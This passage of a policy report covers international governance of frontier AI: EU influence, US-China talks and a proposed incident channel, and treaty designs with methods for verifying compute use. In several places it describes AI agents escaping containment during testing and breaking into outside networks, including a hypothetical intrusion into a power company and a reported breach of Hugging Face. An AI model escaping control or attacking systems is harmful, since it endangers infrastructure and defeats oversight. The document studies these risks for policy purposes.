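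Manipulation points the other way, since its place in OpenAI's joint document probably owes something to the EU.

Researchers could get better evidence by checking whether companies changed their frameworks before or after each draft of the Code, and whether they adopted features found only in EU rules. They could also compare how a company tests a model it sells in Europe with how it tests one it keeps out. If companies outside Europe slow their preparations in response to the delay to the EU's high-risk rules, the law was driving those preparations. On present evidence, co-evolution explains where the shared ideas came from better than EU law does, though EU law helps explain some of the details that companies now put in writing.

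### Retreat, lobbying and trade pressure

A strict rule can also lead a company to withdraw a product or make a separate version. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes American companies that challenged EU digital rules in court or redesigned only their European services. Strict rules may also explain some of the late AI releases in Europe.

Companies that face several rules have good reason to want a single rule, but it need not be the strictest. CSIS reports that New York's legislators removed a duty to use outside evaluators after fierce opposition. California's legislators dropped a similar duty. A federal law could make the weaker version the most that any state could require. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to using California's law, SB 53, in this way, partly because it would be hard to update and would give agencies no power to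 set minimum safety standards. If Congress adopted SB 53's text and pre-empted state laws, Illinois would lose its audit requirement. Illinois also has a rule that a federal standard must include audits, but that rule would not prevent the loss because it governs only what Illinois chooses to recognise.

Evidence on trade pressure is weaker. Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Ratchet* (2026) attributes the EU's delay of its high-risk rules to both American trade pressure and Europe's own worries about competitiveness, two causes that are hard to separate. The delay left the duties for frontier models in place, so any trade pressure had not loosened them by early December 2026.

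A US export directive from June 2026 cut European customers off from two Anthropic models, the most abrupt cross-border effect of that year.

### Many bodies or one?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether a single international body would do better than many overlapping rules and institutions. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, they looked for an answer in the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements.

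A central body can be powerful enough that countries avoid conflicting with it, as when they kept trade measures out of environmental treaties because of the World Trade Organization. Separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to correct this. A single body is also cheaper for poor countries and campaign groups, which cannot send experts to every meeting.

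Central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body also has to choose between wide membership and demanding rules, and a badly designed one can block better efforts for years. Cihon and colleagues think such a body could be worse than fragmentation.

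There are arguments for and against "forum shopping", in which governments pick the venue that suits them. Campaigners secured a ban on landmines by leaving a stalled forum. But rich countries also moved talks on intellectual property to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries.

Later proposals have tended to divide the work. Dennis and colleagues, for example, favoured international cooperation on only some tasks. Christoph's common template would let national regulators stay separate but use each other's results. The leaders who signed the Call for Control were more in favour of a central institution.

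Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring whether a fragmented system's rules conflict, whether its bodies coordinate and whether it can fill gaps. The present rules conflict fairly little, since a developer can satisfy the EU and three US states with largely the same safety framework. The sharpest conflict came when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from British testers.

Technical staff coordinate well, but governments do so poorly. The AI safety institutes run joint tests, while neither the United States nor China joined the 2026 Paris Declaration. Governments also have to choose between wide membership and demanding rules. The New Delhi declaration has far more signatories than the EU has members, but it requires little of its signatories.

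The system is therefore fragmented, though its core, the EU and a few US states, is fairly coordinated. It is weakest at filling gaps. For example, the US state laws define a reportable incident narrowly, and none of the declarations that followed the Hugging Face breach widened that definition.

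## Can the United States and China agree on frontier AI risks?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of frontier AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. By early December 2026, they had not agreed on any limit that developers in either country would have to follow.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Meeting | Main result | What stayed disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
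| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks on AI risks | Each side criticised the other's conduct |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | How either side would check this |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to open a dialogue on AI | Whether the leaders had also agreed on guardrails |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident |
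| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump reported support for "minimum guardrails" | What the guardrails are, and whether China agrees |

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The American side said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and it wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. The Biden administration never held a second round.

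That November in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping made a more specific promise, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published it in similar words. The promise does not cover AI used to warn leaders of an incoming attack, although a false warning could be as dangerous as giving a machine launch authority.

Mythos gave the Trump administration a reason to restart the talks. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American officials said they would explore a new channel to discuss AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Afterwards, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together" on guardrails, which he described only as the standard ones. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) went further, reporting that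 the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails. But Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) noted that nobody signed anything. An oral understanding could explain both reports, but developers would have no rules to follow.

Chinese and US officials held the first session of the new AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade talks, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. After the visit, both governments announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

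*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said it respected the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but the state news agency Xinhua still wrote "AI" when it quoted Xi in November. The difference in wording probably has little practical effect.

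The leaders differed more on substance. On 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House the same day, Xi called for safeguards, according to The Business Times's *‘Under human control’* (2026), so Trump's description of China's position was at best incomplete.

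Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not discussed a definition. He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xinhua's account, which Xiong (2026) edited for Guangming Online as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, does not mention guardrails, but reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

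The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which he considered a major achievement of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then only to launching a "major military operation". A ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles might break the first rule but not the second. Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement either. It is hard to hold China to an agreement that only the United States has described, though the omission doesn't prove that China rejects it.

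### Has the dialogue met since September?

The governments scheduled the next session for November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and they may count that as the promised exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials by early December.

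There is no public sign that the incident channel is operating either. Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two governments could be using a channel in secret. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

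### How an incident channel would work

Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a fuller arrangement in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They want a standing body that would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share routine information, set up procedures for notifying the other side, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists.

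Such a procedure might help if an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing escaped and broke into the control systems of an American power company. American engineers could see that the intrusion came from China, but they could not tell whether it was an accident or an attack by the Chinese military. An early warning from Beijing could prevent retaliation.

The two governments would have to agree in advance on which incidents require a notice. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The power company incident would clearly qualify. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face might not, although it was an early sign that agents could escape and attack outsiders. A threshold based on what the model did, such as breaking into a foreign network without instructions,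 would catch more of these early cases, but it would also produce more notices, and officials could start to ignore them.

The developer usually learns of an incident first. It would tell an agency in its own country, which would warn a named counterpart abroad. The agency might never hear of the incident, though, because neither California's incident rules nor China's rules for generative AI would clearly require a developer to report a model's escape during internal testing.

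A useful first notice could be short, covering when the incident began, which systems it affects, whether it is still going on, and what the developer is doing to stop it. It should also include a statement that the government did not order the intrusion, and technical details that help the victim block it, such as the addresses the agent is using. The sender would not need to reveal how the model works.

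A government might stay silent because warning the other side means admitting that a domestic company lost control of its model. The warning may also reveal how capable the model is or identify a security flaw that the government's own spies want to use. If the victim might never trace the attack, silence can look safer. The government also has to worry about whether the other side will believe it, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. Regular contact would help, because officials who have received accurate notices about small incidents have more reason to trust one about a large incident.

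### What the maritime precedent shows

Godek and Elmgren base their design on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss the safety of their ships and aircraft. They conclude that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

The agreement has lasted, but with interruptions. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. An AI channel could likewise fail because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

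The maritime talks are also a poor guide to emergencies, since the two sides mostly use them to review past encounters and try to prevent new ones. The two militaries have a telephone link for urgent contact, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Any AI procedure should therefore let working-level technical staff send and acknowledge a notice without waiting for a minister's permission.

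*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 while still building weapons against each other, so rivals can cooperate on accidents without ending their competition. But each government controlled its own nuclear weapons and would have known about an accidental launch. Private companies control frontier models, and some have been slow to notice what their own agents were doing.

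### Where their interests overlap

Both countries would suffer if a terrorist group used an AI model to make a pathogen or shut down hospitals. Chinese guidance and American company frameworks already cover these dangers. Neither government would gain from a war that began because someone mistook an escaped AI agent for an attack. Bessent gave a similar reason for the dialogue, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

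These interests are real, but they make some agreements easier than others. A limit on releasing the weights of dangerous models would do a lot to keep them from terrorists. But it would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, while American companies mostly keep their best models closed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Beijing also uses open-weight models to win friends abroad. An agreement on accidents is easier, since both countries have developers whose agents could escape and neither would have to give up a product to send a warning.

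### Chips and distillation

Export controls on chips are the oldest obstacle. American officials see their technological lead as protection, and Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. The controls look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back, and a proposal to slow the most advanced models could look like another. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

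Events in 2026 made it less plausible that Washington could trade chips for safety commitments from China, at least with the chips it was offering. Asia Times reported that by May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, but Nvidia had delivered none because Beijing was urging companies to buy Chinese chips. In November Bessent said there were still few orders. China might want newer chips or the machines that make them much more, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

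Supply chains have become part of the same contest. The American-led Pax Silica group does not include China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a bill, the MATCH Act, that would align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. China has leverage through its rare earth supplies, and the Shenzhen meeting did not settle that dispute either. These measures don't prevent an incident channel, but they make it harder to agree on anything that could slow one country's progress, because each government is building alliances and industries to outlast the other.

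Companies are also in dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that, in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although it can break a developer's terms of use.

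The accusations matter for safety talks because American companies will hesitate to share detailed test results with competitors they think are copying them. They have less reason to hesitate over general testing methods, many of which AI safety institutes already publish, or over incident notices, which can leave out most of what a competitor would want.

### Who would do the talking?

The two governments have put AI into a trade negotiation, so senior officials can discuss it regularly, including Bessent, who has Trump's attention. But trade officials do not test models, and a tariff dispute could stop the AI talks too. Diplomats and security officials led the 2024 talks in Geneva, so the new dialogue cannot rely much on the personal contacts made there.

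Neither country has an obvious agency to run the channel, since the American testing centre is weak and China splits responsibility for AI among several ministries. If each government sends whoever is responsible at home, a cybersecurity engineer could end up meeting with a trade diplomat. Godek and Elmgren's subgroups would partly solve this by matching people who do similar work. They would leave military AI in the physical world to existing defence channels. Trump and Xi also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

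### Does Trump's opposition to global rules rule out a deal?

In September, Michael Kratsios of the White House welcomed dialogue with China but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump said the same month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

This position leaves room for a warning channel, shared testing methods and perhaps a promise about military decisions, because none of them requires an international regulator. It is much harder to reconcile with a limit on what companies may build. Trump's remark about minimum guardrails, eight weeks after he rejected new ones, may reflect a real change, and the summer's incidents gave him reasons to reconsider. But he made it in an interview on the same day he rejected strong regulation, so it is weak evidence of a new policy.

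### What Chinese experts have written

Some leading Chinese scientists want much stronger limits on AI than either government has agreed to. The computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin and the policy scholar Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The article argued that companies and governments were not prepared for highly capable autonomous systems. The three also backed a statement from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, which called for red lines against AI that copies itself without human approval, helps make weapons of mass destruction or carries out serious cyberattacks on its own.

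Other Chinese writers give more weight to American policy. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued in the *South China Morning Post* in February 2025 that geopolitics should not get in the way of cooperation on AI safety. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses the May summit alongside the MATCH Act and a report that Anthropic published during the summit. In the report, Anthropic warned that Chinese developers could use distillation and overseas computing to come within months of American models. To a Chinese reader, an American company known for its concern about safety was arguing for tighter controls on China while the two presidents discussed cooperation.

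None of these experts speaks for the Chinese government, and scientists who sign international statements are probably keener on cooperation than most officials. Their *Science* article proposes that regulators require developers to report incidents, which each country could do without waiting for the other. Officials in either country would then have incident reports to send through the channel.

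## What would a binding international agreement need?

A binding agreement on frontier AI would have to settle what it limits or requires, who joins, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and how the terms can change. Researchers have answered these questions very differently, partly because they disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is.

### Three designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that international bodies could do, including safety research, setting standards, checking compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. It groups them into four possible institutions: an expert commission, a standards organisation, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint safety research project. The UN's scientific panel now does much of what the commission would do. The standards organisation would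 be closest to a binding agreement.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) designed such an organisation in more detail. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a country could fail certification because its rules were too lax or it did not enforce them. Other members would then refuse to import goods made with its AI, and could stop selling chips to that country.

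The most drastic design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty of fifteen articles.

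| | Standards organisation (Ho and colleagues) | Certified countries (Trager and colleagues) | Halt (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Safety standards for advanced models | Minimum safety rules for civilian AI | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 |
| Members | A broad group or a small one | All countries, perhaps starting with a few | The United States and China first, then as many as possible |
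| Who checks | Ranges from self-reporting to inspections | The organisation checks countries, which check companies | A technical body, inspectors and national intelligence services |
| After a breach | Possible loss of access to AI or chips | Loss of certification and trade | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort |
| Changing the terms | Faster expert bodies could help | Members agree on new standards | The technical body can act at once for 30 days; then the United States and China must approve |

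Governments often prefer to let others bear the cost of sanctions. Trager and colleagues suggest addressing this by making trade restrictions a condition of certification. If a country stopped supervising its developers and lost its certificate, every other member's laws would already restrict trade with it. A member that wanted to make an exception would have to change its own law and risk its own certificate. This could work well against a small country. But if the United States lost its certificate, members would have to give up goods and services made with American AI, and few could manage without them.

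MIRI's draft treaty would stop most frontier development. It would cap training compute at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP. The United States and China would each have a veto, and together they could amend the treaty for everyone. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable or give up its large chip clusters.

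Proposals from 2026 mostly cover only parts of such a system. The Call for Control in September suggested a new institution without designing one. That same week, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute urged every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Governments could do this through their own laws without a treaty, but they would have no way to know whether their rivals had stopped.

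### How could inspectors check?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the activities a country declares are real and allowed, and checking that it has not left any out. The paper's methods cover work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. These methods are mostly the same whether the agreement requires safety tests or bans large training runs, because in both cases inspectors need to know which models, data and code a developer used.

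Verification would start with a list of data centres. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would give each cluster's location, how its chips are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the list every 90 days.

Inspectors would then compare the list with records of where chips went. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a data centre. According to the paper, this would be more effective than searching for secret data centres. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find, and governments would have to search for them using sales records,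 data on electricity use and interviews with technicians.

At declared sites, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras. MIRI's draft also allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections per country each year. But the United States and China must both approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Both could still use satellites and spies, but other countries would struggle to check what the two found.

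Checking a training run without exposing secrets is the hardest technical step. Inspectors can start with arithmetic. Suppose a data centre has 4,000 H100 chips, each performing about 490 trillion operations a second, and they run for 60 days:

4,000 × (4.9 × 10^14) × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 10^25 operations

If the company has declared a single training run of 4 × 10^24 operations, the inspectors would ask what the chips did the rest of the time. Power meters could show whether the chips were idle.

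Next, the inspectors could repeat random sections of the declared run. They would start from a saved copy of the half-trained model, use the declared code and data, and check whether they got roughly the same next saved copy. They could do this in a building that both sides help secure. The inspectors would own and guard the computers, while the inspected country would guard the outer room and control what leaves it. That country might let out only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", so the company's model and data would stay inside. A dishonest company might still find ways to fake a run that passes.

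Employees may notice violations that the instruments miss. MIRI's draft would cancel any contract that stops them from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against them or their families, and offer them asylum. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors should meet staff regularly in person, because a government could otherwise prevent a worried employee from reaching an inspector. To limit leaks, staff could answer only an agreed set of questions.

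### Which methods work now?

| Method | Readiness, as of 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Usable with little preparation | A small, loyal team may keep a secret |
| Finding very large data centres | Works | Misses small or well-hidden sites |
| Following new chips from the factory | Feasible if governments admit inspectors | Older chips are already widely dispersed |
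| Power sensors and repeated training runs | Need development and testing | A company may fake its records |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Need development; the strongest versions need new hardware | Engineers would have to redesign parts next to the chips |
| Security features inside chips | Two to five years for strong versions | Hackers have often broken similar features |

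Some of the technology for protecting secrets already exists. Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips, lets two parties supply encrypted data that only an agreed program can read. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But those organisations were cooperating, whereas a government determined to cheat could attack the chips. In 2024, Intel reported 55 flaws in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

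Scher and colleagues take the figure of two to five years from earlier research. They think adding the new features to existing chips could take another one to two years, if governments already know where the chips are. Counting from their November 2025 draft, strong on-chip checks would be ready between late 2028 and late 2032. If existing chips proved impossible to secure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

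An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mainly on people, physical inspections and intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect these to provide some assurance, but they do not know how much. Hundreds of people usually work on a frontier model (Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to Gemini), so a secret project would have many potential whistleblowers. It will have fewer as AI takes over more of the research and the project needs fewer people.

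### Why efficient algorithms and small sites make checking harder

MIRI's draft would let a country leave clusters of up to 16 H100s undeclared. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Few people would wait two years, so the limits on chips would at first help enforce the limits on training.

The fit gets worse as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 after about 4.2 years, and someone could train a model with that capability in a week on chips that nobody has to declare. At the sixfold rate estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the same drop would take about 2.6 years.

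For this reason, MIRI's draft also bans research that makes powerful AI much cheaper to train. This ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to interview. But a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

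Small sites cause a similar problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A country could spread 10,000 chips across 100 buildings, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Governments could lower the size at which a cluster must be declared, but they would then have to inspect many more universities and small companies.

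A limit on training also does not cover models that already exist. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up research towards superintelligence much. That assumption is much weaker now that developers use models for a growing share of their own research. An agreement signed today might have to control how companies use their best models, which is harder to check than whether they are training new ones.

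Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences, such as fixing software flaws before attackers can find them with cheaper models.

### Is nuclear inspection a good model?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. This is a useful comparison because nuclear technology and AI both depend on scarce equipment at a limited number of large sites, but the comparison fails in several ways.

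Dangerous AI models would be harder to control than uranium. The computation needed for one keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. Inspectors could not recover every copy of a stolen model, as they can with stolen uranium. Instruments can measure how enriched uranium is, but inspecting chips wouldn't show what they are used for, because the same chips can train a banned model one day and run a permitted chatbot the next.

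The IAEA also mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to allow inspections of the two leading powers, so the treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent. Their 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years, but it limited weapons that governments owned, whereas companies own most frontier models.

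Nuclear treaties have been only partly successful. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it. Most people would still call the treaty useful. But MIRI's researchers believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so by their standard an AI treaty that worked only as well as the nuclear one would be a failure.

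### Is civil aviation a better one?

The certification design borrows from civil aviation, where an international body sets standards, each country supervises its own airlines, and other countries can refuse unsafe flights. Each country's regulator would deal with its own AI companies, so a developer would not have to show its model to foreign inspectors.

Officials can see which country an aircraft came from when it lands, but an AI model can arrive over the internet or inside another product. If a Canadian company buys accounting software, a customs officer has no easy way to know whether the programmers used a model from an uncertified country.

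Aviation engineers also know much more about testing aircraft than AI researchers know about testing models for loss of control. Ho and colleagues point out that international standards take a long time to write, while a frontier model can be out of date in a year. Commercial incentives differ too. An airline with frequent crashes loses customers, but a developer that skips safety tests may gain a lead.

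The aviation treaty exempts military aircraft, and Trager and colleagues likewise leave out military AI because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. The exemption is a bigger problem for AI than for aviation because the same general-purpose model can serve both a bank and an army. A government could avoid the rules by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

### Objections and replies

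**Secrecy.** The British think tank Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to avoid such access, but most are not ready. MIRI's draft agreement would require more than China is likely to accept. For a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data under supervision, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. OpenAI would probably object as strongly as DeepSeek. Certification protects secrets better, but it requires each country to trust the others' regulators.

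A country might cheat or leave the agreement once it had a lead. Scher and colleagues propose responding with intelligence gathering, sanctions and, if everything else fails, attacks on data centres. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips. The threat of attack might deter a small country, but it is much less credible against either of these nuclear powers, and carrying it out could start the kind of war the agreement should prevent.

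**Concentrated power.** The halt would give two governments great power over a widely used technology, including the ability to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse this power, but argue that an unrestricted race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument supports the treaty over a race, but it doesn't justify denying other countries a vote on amendments. Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier developers seats on the organisation's board.

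**Lost benefits.** Stopping frontier training could delay new medicines and other discoveries. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other specialised uses, but the world would still lose the benefits of better general-purpose models. Whether to accept this loss depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed humans at every task. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could reasonably prefer certification, which sets safety rules without stopping progress.

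**The political will is missing.** Chatham House considers binding cooperation nearly impossible under current conditions and thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis. Scher and colleagues agree that the will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and sharing the locations of large data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that rivals cooperated fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The breaches of summer 2026 led to more talks and voluntary texts but no treaty, so a treaty would probably require a much worse incident or a different view of the same risks.

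### What could national and US state laws supply?

A treaty binds countries, which then have to pass laws that bind their companies. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that applied the convention's rules to American businesses. All three designs for an AI treaty would need similar laws, and some of the parts already exist.

| What a treaty would need | What existing laws provide | What is missing |
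|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Developers must notify the European Commission at 10^25 FLOP | The equivalent US federal duty ended in January 2025 |
| Licences | China requires registration of many public AI services; New York will require large developers to file a statement | Approval before training |
| Incident reports | The EU and three US states require them | A duty to share them with other countries |
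| Independent checks | EU evaluations; Illinois audits from 2028 | Access for international inspectors |
| Whistleblower protection | California protects risk staff; Illinois will protect more employees | Protection for reports to an international body |
| Penalties | EU fines and recalls; fines in US states | Penalties for hiding chips |

The largest gap is in tracking chips. None of the frontier laws in the table creates a full register of who owns large clusters. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer, since it would have required cloud companies to check their customers.

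A federal law to carry out a treaty could reuse the state systems. Congress could, for example, let a developer's Illinois audit count as evidence of compliance, or tell California's emergency office to forward incident reports to a federal agency, which would share them abroad. If Congress instead displaced the state laws without replacing their duties, it would have to rebuild these systems before carrying out a treaty.

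Constitutional rights would also affect the details. Under the 1998 chemical weapons law, officials need a warrant if a company refuses an inspection, so an AI treaty that promised access within 24 hours would need judges who could act quickly. A ban on publishing certain AI research would probably face a free speech challenge. Since 1946, the United States has treated some nuclear weapons research as secret from the moment someone writes it down, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether that is constitutional.
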